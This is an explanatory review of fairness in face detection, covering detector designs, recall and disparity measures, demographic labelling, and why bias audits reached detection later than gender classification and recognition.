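# Fairness in face detection: why it was studied late, and how its errors reach later stages of facial analysis

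## What does a face detector do, and how is its fairness measured?

Face detection, which some researchers call face localisation, is the task of finding each human face in an image and marking its position, usually with a rectangle called a bounding box. Cameras use it to choose where to focus. Border kiosks, exam-monitoring software and programs that estimate age or emotion also depend on it, because they analyse faces that a detector has already located. If the detector misses a face, these systems cannot analyse it.

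Most researchers who study fairness in face detection test whether a detector finds the faces of different groups of people equally often. The result depends on how closely the detector's box must fit a face to count as a match, how confident the detector must be before it reports a face, and who decided which group each person belongs to.

### One photograph, stage by stage

A photograph taken by a camera at an airport kiosk shows a traveller's head and shoulders, a stretch of wall and perhaps another passenger in the background. The face detector takes in the whole picture and returns a list of boxes. *Enhancing Fairness in Face Detection in Computer Vision Systems* (Yang, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) represents each entry as five numbers, $(x, y, w, h, p)$: the coordinates of the box's top left corner, its width and height, and the detector's confidence that the box holds a face.

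The next stage locates landmarks, which are fixed points on the face. A common set has five: the two eye centres, the tip of the nose and the two corners of the mouth. The software then rotates, scales and crops the picture so that these points fall in roughly the same places in every picture. This step, called alignment, reduces the variation in head tilt that later stages must handle.

*Performance Differentials in Deployed Biometric Systems Caused by Open-Source Face Detectors* (Cook, Cuffney and colleagues, 2025) describes acquisition as capturing a sample and then having the system declare it suitable under its own policy. One system may accept any picture in which it detects a face, while another may also require the face to pass a quality filter.

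The kiosk then reaches the stage that most people think of as facial analysis. It may compare the face with the photograph in a passport (verification) or search for it in a gallery of known people (identification). A different product would use the same aligned face to predict age, gender or expression. If acquisition fails at the kiosk, staff have to check the traveller's identity by hand, which Cook and colleagues describe as inconvenient and potentially prone to error. When software scans photographs without anyone monitoring it, there may be no record that it missed a face.

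Detection is therefore a different task from recognition, which identifies whose face it is, and from classifying a picture as "face" or "not face". A classifier gives a single answer for a picture that someone has already cropped, while a detector must consider many positions and sizes, decide about each, and locate the face. Yang and colleagues complain that the literature sometimes confuses detection with classification, citing a 2019 paper by Alexander Amini and others that used "detection" for classification without localisation. The confusion matters for fairness because a test on neatly cropped portraits leaves out the small, turned and half-hidden faces that are hard to find.

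### How detectors find faces

*Robust Real-Time Face Detection* (Viola and Jones, 2004) describes the detector that made face detection fast enough for everyday use. The detector slides a small window over a greyscale image at many positions and scales, and tests each window for simple patterns of light and dark. Each pattern, called a Haar-like feature, compares neighbouring rectangles by subtracting the total pixel brightness of one from that of the other. A window of 24 by 24 pixels allows about 160,000 such features.

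Two devices make this affordable. One is the integral image, a table in which each entry holds the sum of all the pixels above and to the left of a point:

$$ii(x,y)=\sum_{x'\le x,\;y'\le y} i(x',y')$$

With that table, the program can get the sum over a rectangle of any size from the four entries at its corners. The other device, a learning algorithm called AdaBoost, selects the few features worth computing. In each round it selects the single feature and cut-off that best separate example faces from non-faces, then gives more weight in the next round to the examples it got wrong. The first feature it selected compares the eye region with the upper cheeks, which are often lighter. The second compares the eyes with the bridge of the nose.

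Viola and Jones arranged the chosen features in a cascade of 38 stages. The first stage uses only two features and throws out about half of the non-face windows while keeping close to 100% of the faces. Windows that survive go on to longer tests. Since nearly all windows contain no face, the program computes on average only 8 of its 6,060 features per window. The price is that a rejection at any stage is final. If stage $i$ passes a share $d_i$ of the faces that reach it, the whole cascade finds

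$$D=\prod_{i=1}^{K} d_i$$

of them. Ten stages that each keep 99% of faces keep about 90% between them, so a small weakness for one kind of face, repeated from stage to stage, adds up to a considerable one. OpenCV, a free and very widely used software library for computer vision, still includes a ready-trained Haar cascade.

Dlib, another free library, instead uses a detector that describes a window by the directions in which brightness changes. The program divides the window into small cells, measures how strongly the edges in each cell run in each direction, and joins these measurements into a list called a histogram of oriented gradients, or HOG. A linear classifier multiplies each number in the list by a learned weight, adds up the results and reports a face if the total exceeds a cut-off. The release announcement from dlib (2014) describes training the supplied face detector in about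 three minutes on about 3,000 images from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of photographs. The developer, Davis King, explained below the post that he had picked the images by hand and trained separate templates for different poses of the head. HOG suits objects that keep roughly the same shape, and a single template works poorly for a face that turns.

Modern detectors use neural networks, which learn their own features from many labelled examples. *Joint Face Detection and Alignment using Multi-task Cascaded Convolutional Networks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) introduced MTCNN, which keeps the cascade design. The program resizes the image to several scales. A small network proposes candidate windows, a larger one rejects many of them and corrects the position of the rest, and a third produces the final boxes and five facial landmarks. After each network, the program merges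 heavily overlapping candidates to avoid drawing several boxes around one face.

*RetinaFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2019) detects faces in a single pass. It lays a dense set of reference boxes, called anchors, over the image. A picture of 640 by 640 pixels gets 102,300 anchors, three quarters of them reserved for the smallest faces. For each anchor, the network outputs a face score, a correction to the box and five landmarks. It was trained on WIDER FACE, a public collection of 32,203 images in which people have drawn boxes around 393,703 faces, and which much of the fairness research also uses. YOLO ("You Only Look Once") is a family of general object detectors that divide the image into a grid and predict boxes for every cell in one pass. *YOLO5Face* (2021) adapts one of them to faces, on the reasoning that a face is an object like any other and needs no special kind of detector.

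### What the confidence threshold does

All of these detectors produce scores, and someone has to choose the confidence threshold, the minimum score at which the software reports a face. Lowering the threshold recovers faces that scored too low to be reported, but it also causes the software to report more patches of wall and foliage as faces.

Viola and Jones measured the trade-off between finding more faces and making fewer false detections on a test set of 130 images containing 507 faces. At a strict setting, their detector found 76.1% of the faces and made 10 false detections. At a looser setting, it found 91.4% and made 50 false detections. At the loosest setting they list, it found 94.1% and made 422 false detections, nearly as many as its correct ones.

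The threshold also affects fairness, even though it is the same for everyone. If one group's faces mostly score above 0.9 and another's cluster around 0.7, perhaps because of poor contrast or lighting, a detector with a threshold of 0.5 will find nearly everyone. Raising the threshold to 0.8 will make the same detector miss much of the second group but hardly any of the first. A reported gap therefore describes the detector at a particular threshold.

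### What counts as a found face

A box on the wall behind the traveller should not count as finding the traveller. Researchers therefore compare each predicted box with the box a person drew, and measure how well the two agree. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area the boxes share divided by the area they cover together:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

IoU runs from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for a perfect match. If the true box is 100 pixels square and the predicted box is the same size but shifted 25 pixels to the right, they share 7,500 square pixels and together cover 12,500, so the IoU is 0.6. The face counts as found under the common requirement of 0.5 but as missed under a requirement of 0.7, even though a person looking at the picture would say the detector had found it.

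Each result now falls into one of three classes. A true positive (TP) is a predicted box that matches a real face. A false positive (FP), or false detection, matches none. A false negative (FN), or missed face, is a real face that no predicted box matches. Two rates follow:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP}\qquad\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

Recall is the share of real faces that the detector finds. Precision is the share of its boxes that contain a face. In the test by Viola and Jones, moving from the strictest to the loosest of the settings above raised recall from 76% to 94% but lowered precision from about 97% to about 53%. Developers usually rank detectors by average precision (AP), which is the area under the curve of precision plotted against recall for every possible threshold.

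The IoU requirement can change such a figure greatly. Deng and colleagues tested one version of RetinaFace on the hardest faces in WIDER FACE and measured an average precision of 91.7% at an IoU of 0.5, but 52.3% when they averaged over requirements from 0.5 to 0.95. Fairness studies also use different requirements. Yang and colleagues average recall from 0.5 to 0.95. Moussi, Ronval and colleagues (2026), in *WIDER-FAIR*, average from 0.5 to 0.65 in their main comparisons, and *Are Face Detection Models Biased?* (2022) gives disparities at 0.6. Readers cannot safely compare gaps across these studies, because stricter measures count more loosely drawn boxes as errors, along with missed faces.

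### Why fairness studies compare recall

Average precision is the standard measure for detectors, but most fairness studies don't use it because it depends on false detections, which are hard to assign to a demographic group. If a detector misses a woman's face, an auditor can count the miss in her group, but if it draws a box around a lampshade, there is no person whose age, sex or skin colour the auditor could record. Yang and colleagues give this as their reason for using recall. *FACET* (2023), a benchmark for testing computer vision systems across demographic groups, uses recall for the same reason when the task is to detect whole people. An auditor might assign a false detection to a person's group if that person is the only one in the photograph, but this doesn't work when there are several people.

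For a group $g$ with $n_g$ faces, of which the detector finds $TP_g$, recall is

$$\text{Recall}_g=\frac{TP_g}{n_g}$$

Equal recall across groups corresponds to a fairness criterion called equality of opportunity, which requires that those who ought to get the favourable result get it at the same rate in every group. Yang and colleagues at one point use the name "equalized odds", a stricter criterion that also requires equal false-positive rates. They actually compute equality of opportunity, because their own argument about unlabelled false detections rules out the stricter criterion.

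Recall does not penalize false detections. A program that covered every image in boxes of all sizes would find every face and show no gap between groups, but it would be useless. Comparing two detectors by their recall gaps therefore means little without also counting each one's false detections.

Overall recall can hide a lower recall for a smaller group, so it can't replace the group figures. Suppose a test set holds 9,000 faces from a group with a recall of 0.92 and 1,000 from a group with a recall of 0.85. The overall recall is 0.913, close to the larger group's figure. Yang and colleagues instead weight the groups equally by averaging their recalls, which gives 0.885 here. They call this average the calibrated detection rate.

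### One result, several sizes

If a test has 1,000 faces in each of two groups, A and B, and the detector finds 920 in group A and 850 in group B, its recalls are 0.92 and 0.85. The most direct measure of the disparity is the difference between the recalls, 7 percentage points, which means the detector misses 70 more faces per thousand in group B.

Several papers, among them those of Yang and Moussi and their colleagues, report the standard deviation of the group recalls instead. With $K$ groups and a mean group recall of $\bar R$, Moussi and colleagues define

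$$\text{Disparity}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{g}\left(\text{Recall}_g-\bar R\right)^2}$$

For groups A and B, the mean recall is 0.885 and each group's recall is 0.035 away from it, so the disparity is 0.035. With two groups, this measure always equals half the gap between them, so a reader who takes "a disparity of 3.5%" to be the whole gap will underestimate it by half. Some software divides by $K-1$ instead of $K$, which would give 0.049 here.

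The standard deviation of recall across groups can shrink as more groups are added, even if recall for the worst-off group stays the same. If group B has a recall of 0.85 and three other groups have 0.92, the standard deviation is 0.030. With nine other groups at 0.92, it falls to 0.021, although the detector still misses 15 of every 100 faces in group B. This measure of disparity is useful for summarising many groups in one number, but it needs to be reported with each group's recall.

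Another way to measure fairness is to compare misses. The detector misses 8% of the faces in group A and 15% of those in group B, so it is nearly twice as likely to miss a face in group B (15 / 8 ≈ 1.9). But the ratio of the two recalls, calculated from the same four counts, is 0.85 / 0.92 ≈ 0.92, which sounds close to equality.

The odds ratio is a relative of the ratio of misses. The odds of a miss are the number of misses divided by the number of finds, and with $m_A$ and $m_B$ for the miss rates of the two groups,

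$$\text{OR}=\frac{m_B/(1-m_B)}{m_A/(1-m_A)}=\frac{150/850}{80/920}\approx 2.0$$

Unlike the other ratios, the odds ratio shows the same size of difference whether one counts misses or finds. If the odds of a miss are twice as high for group B, the odds of a find are half as high. The odds ratio nearly equals the ratio of miss rates when misses are rare but is larger when they are common, so readers who take "twice the odds" to mean "twice as likely" will overstate the difference.

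The detector in the example is in the middle of the range. Two invented detectors, one very good and one very poor, show how much the measures can differ.

| Recall in groups A and B | Gap in points | Standard deviation | Ratio of misses | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.998 and 0.990 | 0.8 | 0.004 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.92 and 0.85 | 7 | 0.035 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.60 and 0.50 | 10 | 0.050 | 1.25 | 1.5 |

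The very good detector is the fairest of the three and the poor one the least fair when measured by the gap, but the ratio of misses reverses this order. Both rankings are valid. The gap measures how many additional people in group B the detector misses, which matters to someone deciding how many staff a kiosk needs. The ratio measures how unevenly the misses fall, which matters more when a detector will process millions of faces and even a small miss rate leaves many undetected. The same result can look small as a standard deviation and large as a ratio of misses, so a developer and a critic can each quote the measure that suits them.

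The measured 7-point gap is also subject to chance. With 1,000 faces per group, its 95% margin of error is a little under 3 points either way. With 100 faces per group, the margin would be nearly 9 points, too wide to rule out that the detector does equally well on both groups. These margins assume that each face is an independent trial. In crowd photographs, dozens of faces share the same light and camera, so the real margins are likely to be wider.

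### Failures in a complete system

Recall suits a collection of photographs in which somebody has marked every face. A kiosk needs measures that begin with the people who walk up to it. Cook and colleagues, who tested such kiosks with volunteers, distinguish a failure to acquire from a failure to detect:

$$\text{failure-to-acquire rate}=\frac{\text{people with no image, or none that passes the quality check}}{\text{all people who used the system}}$$

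$$\text{failure-to-detect rate}=\frac{\text{images for which the detector returns no valid box}}{\text{all images given to the detector}}$$

A failure to acquire can have any cause, including a badly aimed camera, a traveller who moved, a strict quality filter or a detector that found nothing, while a failure to detect concerns only the detector. The two rates also have different denominators. Someone the camera never photographed counts as a failure to acquire, but the failure-to-detect rate leaves them out because there is no image to give the detector.

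When every image contains exactly one face, the failure-to-detect rate resembles one minus recall. The two differ slightly because Cook and colleagues relied on two reviewers, rather than IoU, to decide which boxes were valid. The reviewers checked by eye whether each box included both eyes, the nose and the mouth. This tests whether a box is usable, and a box can pass while fitting the face more loosely than a strict IoU requirement would allow.

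Tests with volunteers raise another difficulty, which is that personal characteristics come bundled together. Older people more often wear glasses, for example, so a raw comparison of age groups is partly a comparison of glasses. Cook and colleagues deal with this by modelling the logarithm of the odds of failure as a sum of contributions:

$$\ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}=\beta_0+\beta_1x_1+\dots+\beta_kx_k$$

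Here $\pi$ is the probability of failure and each $x$ is a characteristic. They began with race, age, sex, height, skin lightness, head covering and glasses, then kept only those that improved the model enough to justify the added complexity. Raising $e$ to the power of a characteristic's coefficient $\beta$ gives the odds ratio for that characteristic, with the others held constant. In the example with groups A and B, where group is the only characteristic, the coefficient would be 0.71, since $e^{0.71}$ is about 2.0. How much a given odds ratio changes a person's risk depends on their starting risk. Doubling the odds raises a 1% risk of failure to roughly 2%, and a 40% risk to 57%.

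### Where the group labels come from

Every one of these measures presupposes that each face has a group, and there are several ways of assigning one.

Perceived labels come from people who look at the photograph. There is hardly an alternative for WIDER FACE, because nobody can go back and ask the people in its crowd scenes. Yang and colleagues had a commercial service label some 37,000 of its faces for gender, age group and skin tone, using the majority label from three annotators per face. If more than one annotator was unsure about an attribute, the researchers left the face out of the analysis of that attribute. Moussi and colleagues had a single annotator label 16,256 images for sex and for four ethnic groups, and discarded a whole image if any face in it was in doubt. Both policies are sensible, but they tend to remove the hardest cases from the test, because a face too dark or blurred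 for a person to label is often one that a detector would miss.

Self-reported labels record how people identify, though the categories may still be coarse. The volunteers who tried the kiosks gave their own age, gender, height and race when they signed up. Cook and colleagues offered seven options for race but had to merge them into Black, White and Other because some had too few members to analyse.

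Measured labels come from an instrument. The same researchers pressed a calibrated colour meter to each volunteer's left and right temples and averaged the readings to get skin lightness, written $L^*$, on a standard scale from 0 (black) to 100 (white). The reading does not depend on the kiosk's lighting or on anyone's opinion. Because the person must be present, such data come from scenario tests rather than from photographs collected on the web. A scenario test is a trial of a complete system with live volunteers under simulated conditions of use.

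Skin type, skin lightness and race are three different things, though they are easily confused. Skin type is usually rated on the six-step scale that the dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick devised to describe how skin burns and tans in sunlight. An annotator who applies the scale to a photograph judges the colour in the picture, which depends on exposure and lighting as well as on the skin. Moussi and colleagues labelled ethnicity instead, partly because they found two pictures of Barack Obama in their own data in which his skin had visibly different tones. Their other reason was that European Union law protects people from discrimination by racial or ethnic origin and does not use the term "skin tone".

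Yet race is a poor proxy for skin lightness, which can vary widely among people who report the same race and overlap between races. Cook and colleagues recorded both for the same volunteers, and measured lightness predicted the failures better than self-reported race did. Race is still the right category for a claim of racial discrimination, whatever the physical mechanism. An engineer trying to find out why the detector fails would learn more from skin lightness measured with a colour meter.

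Random labelling mistakes shrink the measured gap by a predictable amount. If annotators put one face in ten into the wrong group, in both groups of the worked example, each labelled group becomes a mixture of the two. Recall is then 0.913 for the group labelled A and 0.857 for the group labelled B, so the gap shrinks from 7 points to 5.6. Mistakes that depend on the lighting are worse. If annotators tend to assign dimly lit faces to the darker-skinned group regardless of whose faces they are, the label partly measures the lighting, and some of the gap between the labelled groups will be due to lighting.

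## How much less has face detection been audited than later stages?

People complained publicly about face detectors before most research on bias in facial analysis was done. In December 2009 a YouTube video showed an HP webcam that followed a white woman's face but did not respond to her Black colleague's. *FairFace* (Kärkkäinen and Joo, 2019), which introduced a racially balanced collection of face photographs, mentions another well-known case, in which Nikon's digital cameras displayed "did someone blink?" to Asian users.

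The HP webcam failed to find a face. The Nikon camera's mistake came at a later stage, since it had probably found a face before checking whether the eyes were shut.

Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had the same trouble as the man in the HP video. Software detected her face only when she put on a white mask. According to *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*, a page by the Algorithmic Justice League, which she founded, such struggles with face detection inspired her master's research. In her thesis, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini, 2017), she calls detection the "fundamental task" of facial analysis and warns that developers present detection software as general purpose even when it works better for some groups than for others. Yet her experiments test a later stage, gender classification, using four classifiers that label a face as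 male or female.

### How attention settled on gender classification and recognition

Audits of later stages started first. By 2012, researchers had found that recognition systems used by US police were less accurate for women, Black people and people aged 18 to 30. In 2015, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reported that nine gender classifiers did worse on women's faces than on men's. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the published successor to the thesis, cites both results and adds skin type to the comparison.

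"Gender Shades" tested commercial gender classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ on official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The classifiers gave the wrong gender for up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but for at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. The result made the news, and within about seven months all three companies had released new versions of their services.

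The main text of the paper gives no detection rates and does not explain how the researchers scored a portrait in which a service found no face. There may have been few such portraits, because the sitters mostly faced the camera in good light. Buolamwini and Gebru do, however, list detection, along with identification and verification, among the tasks that future work should test in the same way.

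When Buolamwini repeated the audit in August 2018 with Inioluwa Deborah Raji, they left undetected faces out of the calculation. That is a reasonable way to isolate the quality of a gender classifier, but someone who uses the whole service experiences both kinds of failure. The two ways of scoring are

$$\frac{\text{wrong labels}}{\text{faces found}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\text{wrong labels}+\text{missed faces}}{\text{all faces}}$$

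and they can give very different answers. In August 2019 Kärkkäinen and Joo sent 7,476 photographs of adults to services from Amazon, Microsoft, IBM and Face++, and calculated accuracy both ways. These photographs varied much more in lighting and pose than the parliamentary portraits. Microsoft's service gave the right gender for 97.5% of the faces it found, but for only 80.6% of all the faces, because it had missed so many. The choice also affected the measured disparity. Across 14 groups defined by race and gender, the standard deviation of accuracy was 1.4 percentage points without the missed faces and 4.2 points with them. An audit that dropped undetected faces would have overlooked most of this service's failures and most of the difference between groups. For Amazon's service, which found every face, the choice made no difference.

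NIST then tested face recognition itself for corresponding demographic differences. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) complain that people had widely cited studies of gender classifiers as evidence against face recognition, though those studies had not tested it. They ran 189 recognition algorithms on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The rate at which an algorithm mistook two different people for the same person often varied between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100.

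NIST was also running face detectors throughout this test. A recognition algorithm converts each photograph into a template, a numerical record it can compare with others, and the component that does this contains a detector. But Grother and colleagues do not report failures to enrol, in which a system cannot create a usable record of a person, because, they explain, they had no data on how people interacted with the cameras. Three of their four collections also consisted largely of photographs that met official standards for portraits, and they used no images from the internet or surveillance video. The test therefore provides little evidence about how often detectors miss people in ordinary photographs.

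The NIST researchers recommend that anyone reporting a demographic difference should name the stage at which it arose, such as the camera, the quality check, detection or recognition.

### Why there is no simple count

Dooley, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection*, write that detection has been "vastly understudied from a fairness perspective". They refer readers to two surveys of bias in facial processing and biometrics but don't give a count of studies. *Are Face Detection Models Biased?* also describes research on detection as scarce without giving a count. Researchers who know the field made these statements, but without counts, readers can't know whether recognition has received five times as many audits as detection or fifty times as many.

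Titles and keywords are also an unreliable way to count audits of face detection. *Assessing the Accuracy of Four Popular Face Recognition Tools* (Jung, An and colleagues, 2020) calls the products "face detection tools" in its abstract, so a search for "face detection" would count it as an audit of detection, but it measures how accurately the products infer gender, age and race. *FairFace* does measure how many faces of each race and gender four services found, yet a search of titles would miss it.

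### Five groups and their claims to be first

Five research groups published work on fairness in face detection in 2021 and 2022. Several describe the subject as new, and each added something, though usually something narrower than that description suggests.

The earliest of these papers, *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection* (Dooley, 2021), was posted as a preprint in August 2021, before formal publication. It presents the first detailed benchmark of how well three commercial services withstand noise in an image. According to its abstract, existing critiques already addressed how often a system detects faces of different skin types or perceived genders. A second preprint, *Are Commercial Face Detection Models as Biased as Academic Models?* (Dooley, 2022), compares commercial detectors with academic ones. The group then merged the two into the paper that calls detection vastly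 understudied, so its account of the earlier literature changed considerably in little more than a year.

The claim to be first holds for tests of how noise affects face detection. Dooley and colleagues made 75 damaged copies of each of 66,662 photographs, applying 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, snow and pixelation, at five levels of severity. They then ran three commercial and three academic detectors on the originals and the copies, more than five million pictures in total.

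None of the benchmark's four photo collections came with the face boxes needed as ground truth, so it used each detector's output on the original photograph instead. The scores therefore measure how much noise changes a detector's output. If a detector misses someone in the original and in all 75 noisy copies, its output hasn't changed, so the benchmark doesn't record a missed face. A detector could in principle miss one group far more often than another and still appear equally robust for both groups.

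*Bias and Fairness in Face Detection*, which Menezes, Ferreira and colleagues presented at a Brazilian conference on graphics and image processing in October 2021, examines whose faces detectors miss. It tests five detectors on about 550,000 frames from Casual Conversations, a collection of videos in which paid or volunteer participants state their own age and gender.

Another Brazilian paper, by Ferreira, Almeida and colleagues (2021), appeared six weeks later in *Ethics of AI*. It used pictures from a working system that looks for fraud on public transport in Salvador. The researchers labelled a sample by gender and race, ran several neural-network detectors on it, and tested statistically whether the error rates were related to the labels. This study supplied evidence that the others lacked, because research collections cannot show how a detector performs on the pictures that a particular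 system produces.

Yang and colleagues are more cautious about novelty. They write that there had been "little effort" to identify or reduce bias in detection, and call it a "new topic". Besides labelling faces in WIDER FACE, they tried five methods of reducing the gaps, two of them their own. Jungseock Joo, one of the team, had also co-written *FairFace*, so at least one of them knew that some detection rates by group already existed.

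*Are Face Detection Models Biased?* makes the boldest claim, that bias in locating faces was "currently unexplored". The claim covers only drawing boxes around faces, not classifying whole pictures as Amini and others had done. Even in this narrow sense the study was not alone, since Yang and colleagues scored boxes by IoU in a paper of the same year. The paper's distinctive contribution was a set of 1,774 faces, each with a hand-drawn box and ten further labels, including lighting, blur and the direction of the face. These labels let researchers check whether a gap between groups might be due to the conditions in which people were photographed.

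Timing partly explains the overlap, because papers prepared in the same months cannot easily cite one another. But the literature was still scattered several years later. The 21 references in a 2026 paper by Moussi and colleagues include Menezes and colleagues, Yang and colleagues, and *Are Face Detection Models Biased?*, but not Dooley and colleagues or the study from Salvador. The five groups had published at five different conferences, on graphics, artificial intelligence in Brazil, machine learning, AI ethics, and face and gesture recognition. A researcher who followed only one or two of these fields could easily have believed that nobody had tested detectors for bias.

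This matters in practice because the studies disagree. Menezes and colleagues found that detectors were more likely to miss women, while *Are Face Detection Models Biased?* reports lower detection accuracy for men. Researchers who know of only one of these results have no reason to ask what caused the difference.

### Tests that the claims of neglect leave out

Some results already existed when the groups began their work. Kärkkäinen and Joo had run a test in 2019, and at least one large vendor had published results for its own detector. In November 2019, Google released a model card, a short public document on a model's performance and limits, for the face detector in its cloud service. The card breaks down performance by perceived gender, age and skin tone. Such a document is useful to customers and shows that a company has examined the question, but it is the developer's account of its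 own product and cannot replace a test in which outsiders choose the photographs and compare competing products.

Buolamwini's thesis had described equal performance in pedestrian tracking as a matter of public safety, because self-driving cars rely partly on it to avoid killing people. In 2019 Benjamin Wilson, Judy Hoffman and Jamie Morgenstern tested whether object detectors found pedestrians with lighter and darker skin equally well. Moussi and colleagues cite that paper as a precedent for their own measure of disparity. The method carries over directly to faces, although finding a face is a different task from finding a whole person in a street scene. In both cases a researcher adds group labels to existing boxes and compares how many the detector finds in each group. By 2019, then, researchers had a suitable method and some results for faces, but they lacked a large public collection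 of photographs with both face boxes and group labels.

### Does "understudied" still hold?

Work on bias in face detection has continued, sometimes because researchers studying something else must account for it before they can interpret their main results. *FairDeFace* (2025) is a set of tools for testing face obfuscation, which alters a picture so that software cannot recognise the person in it. It reports the share of faces that a detector finds in each demographic group after the alteration. Some of the differences between groups may come from bias in the detector, as the paper notes, so the researchers chose the most effective detector they could find to reduce that risk.

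Two more recent studies address detection directly. In 2025 Cook and colleagues published the results of their trial with volunteers at two kiosks, which tested complete systems rather than collections of photographs. In 2026 Moussi and colleagues released their labels for WIDER FACE. They still describe the shortage of detection datasets with demographic labels as a key obstacle, four years after Yang and colleagues labelled part of the same collection.

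Calling fairness in face detection unexplored is therefore inaccurate, and already was in 2022. It is still fair to call it understudied compared with recognition, because the difference in the amount of research is plain even without a count of studies.

| Study | What it tested | Systems | Test material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buolamwini and Gebru | Gender classification | 3 | Portraits of 1,270 people |
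| Grother and colleagues | Recognition | 189 | 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people |
| Menezes and colleagues | Detection | 5 | Videos of about 365 people |
| Dooley and colleagues | Detection under noise | 6 | 66,662 photographs and their damaged copies |
| *Are Face Detection Models Biased?* | Detection | 4 | 288 faces |

Developers submitted their algorithms to NIST, which also had access to government photographs with records of sex, age, and race or country of birth. A university group cannot match these advantages. But Gender Shades was a small study by two researchers, no larger than several of the detection papers, and it had far more influence than any of them, so the number and size of audits explain only part of the difference in attention.

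The evidence is thinnest for commercial detectors. The *FairFace* results for commercial services date from August 2019, and companies may have replaced those versions since. Dooley and colleagues tested newer services but did not count the faces missed in undamaged photographs. Most of the other studies tested detectors that anyone can download. Their results apply to the many products built on such software, but reveal little about detectors that companies develop themselves.

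## Why did auditors pass over face detection?

Fairness researchers have rarely explained why they tested gender classification and recognition before detection, so any account of their reasons involves some guesswork. The conditions they worked in are easier to establish, because research teams have described how they collected their photographs, testers have described what buyers of biometric systems ask about, and regulators and companies have published their rules. This evidence supports several compatible explanations.

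### Photographs that a detector had already selected

The best-documented explanation is that auditors lacked public photographs with both face boxes and group labels. Audits also needed boxes around the faces that are hard to find, to show whose faces a detector misses.

Collections with information about the people in them mostly came from research on recognition, and their makers often began by running a detector. *Labeled Faces in the Wild*, by Huang, Ramesh and colleagues, describes this procedure for a collection of 13,233 images of 5,749 people drawn from captioned news photographs. The team ran OpenCV's version of the Viola-Jones detector over the photographs, and then someone removed by hand any boxes that contained no face, people whom nobody could name, and duplicates. Nobody looked for faces that the detector had missed. The finished collection therefore contains almost none of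 the detector's false detections, but it also lacks every face the detector missed. Huang and colleagues note that, as a result, it has few faces seen from the side, from above or from below.

They built it this way on purpose. A recognition method that worked on the output of a common detector would probably also work behind that detector in a complete system, so its developer would not have to worry about detection. This made sense for recognition research, but an audit of the detector on the same images would be circular, since it should find nearly all the faces it had itself selected. Cook and colleagues later tried a detector settings file with the same name as the team's on photographs from a kiosk, and it missed about 8% of the faces.

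Kärkkäinen and Joo also used a detector to build FairFace, although they were trying to avoid a different bias. Many earlier collections consisted of pictures of celebrities and politicians, usually taken by professional photographers in good conditions. Kärkkäinen and Joo took ordinary pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr and detected the faces in them "without any preselection". But the detector still selected faces, because paid workers labelled race, gender and age only for those that it had found and that measured at least 50 by 50 pixels. In WIDER FACE, where people drew the boxes, half of the faces are between 10 and 50 pixels high.

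Yang and colleagues argue that the two earlier audits they knew of, *FairFace* and Dooley's second preprint, used faces that an existing detector had picked out. Such faces tend to be easy to detect, they say, which makes them unsuitable for auditing a detector.

An invented example shows how much such data can hide. Suppose the detector that built a collection finds 95% of the faces in group A and 80% of those in group B. An auditor then tests a second detector, which in both groups finds 98% of the faces that the first one found but only 30% of the faces that it missed. In the collection, the second detector's recall is 98% for both groups, which looks perfectly fair. Its recall among all the faces in the original photographs is

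$$\text{A: } 0.95\times0.98+0.05\times0.30=0.946\qquad\text{B: } 0.80\times0.98+0.20\times0.30=0.844$$

The real gap is 10 percentage points, but the audit measures no gap because the two detectors fail on the same faces. If they failed on unrelated faces, the audit would measure the gap correctly.

The objection is therefore sound, but the *FairFace* audit still has some value. The accuracy figures that Kärkkäinen and Joo reported for Microsoft's service imply that it missed about 17% of the faces, even though another detector had already found them, according to Yang and colleagues. Data of this kind can show that a detector misses people, but finding no misses proves little. Dooley's preprint has a more serious problem, because a benchmark that treats each detector's own output as the truth would hide missed faces whatever images it used.

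### Benchmarks with boxes but no demographic labels

Researchers who developed face detectors had their own image collections, in which people had drawn boxes around the faces. *State of the Art of Quality Assessment of Facial Images* (2022) lists eight public sets with such boxes and describes WIDER FACE as the source of the most common benchmarks. According to *Are Face Detection Models Biased?*, neither WIDER FACE nor three older benchmarks had the annotations needed to study bias. Recognition researchers had also found that a collection made for detection could lack the labels they needed. In *Labeled Faces in the Wild*, Huang, Mattar and colleagues (2008) ruled out one varied set of web photographs for recognition because its makers had built it for detection and had not recorded who the people were.

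*WIDER FACE* probably has no demographic labels because it was designed to explain other kinds of detection error. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2015), a different team from the Yang and colleagues who later studied fairness, wanted a harder test because detectors were already close to the maximum score on existing benchmarks. On one set of 205 images, the best detector had an average precision of 97.2%. They collected pictures of 60 kinds of event through search engines such as Google and Bing, and drew a box around every recognisable face. They then labelled each face for pose and for how much of it was hidden, so that they could tell different types of error apart.

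These labels suited the problems of the time. The team tested four detectors, including the one by Viola and Jones, and none reached an average precision of 30% on the hardest part of the collection. On small faces, the best result was no more than 12%, even when nothing covered them. Differences between men and women may have seemed minor while detectors were failing on most small faces, although the paper does not discuss demographic labels. Many of the faces would also have been hard to label, because an annotator who can draw a box around a face 15 pixels high may not be able to judge the person's age.

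The benchmark then shaped what developers reported. Yang, Luo and colleagues divided it into easy, medium and hard parts using a program that proposes regions likely to contain any kind of object. At 8,000 proposals per image, the program covered 92% of the faces in the easy part, 76% in the medium part and 34% in the hard part. Developers have since reported an average precision for each part, and a public leaderboard ranks detectors by these scores. Dooley used this leaderboard to choose the academic detectors for his audit. Developers who followed this standard procedure could learn how well a detector handled difficult pictures, but not whose faces it missed.

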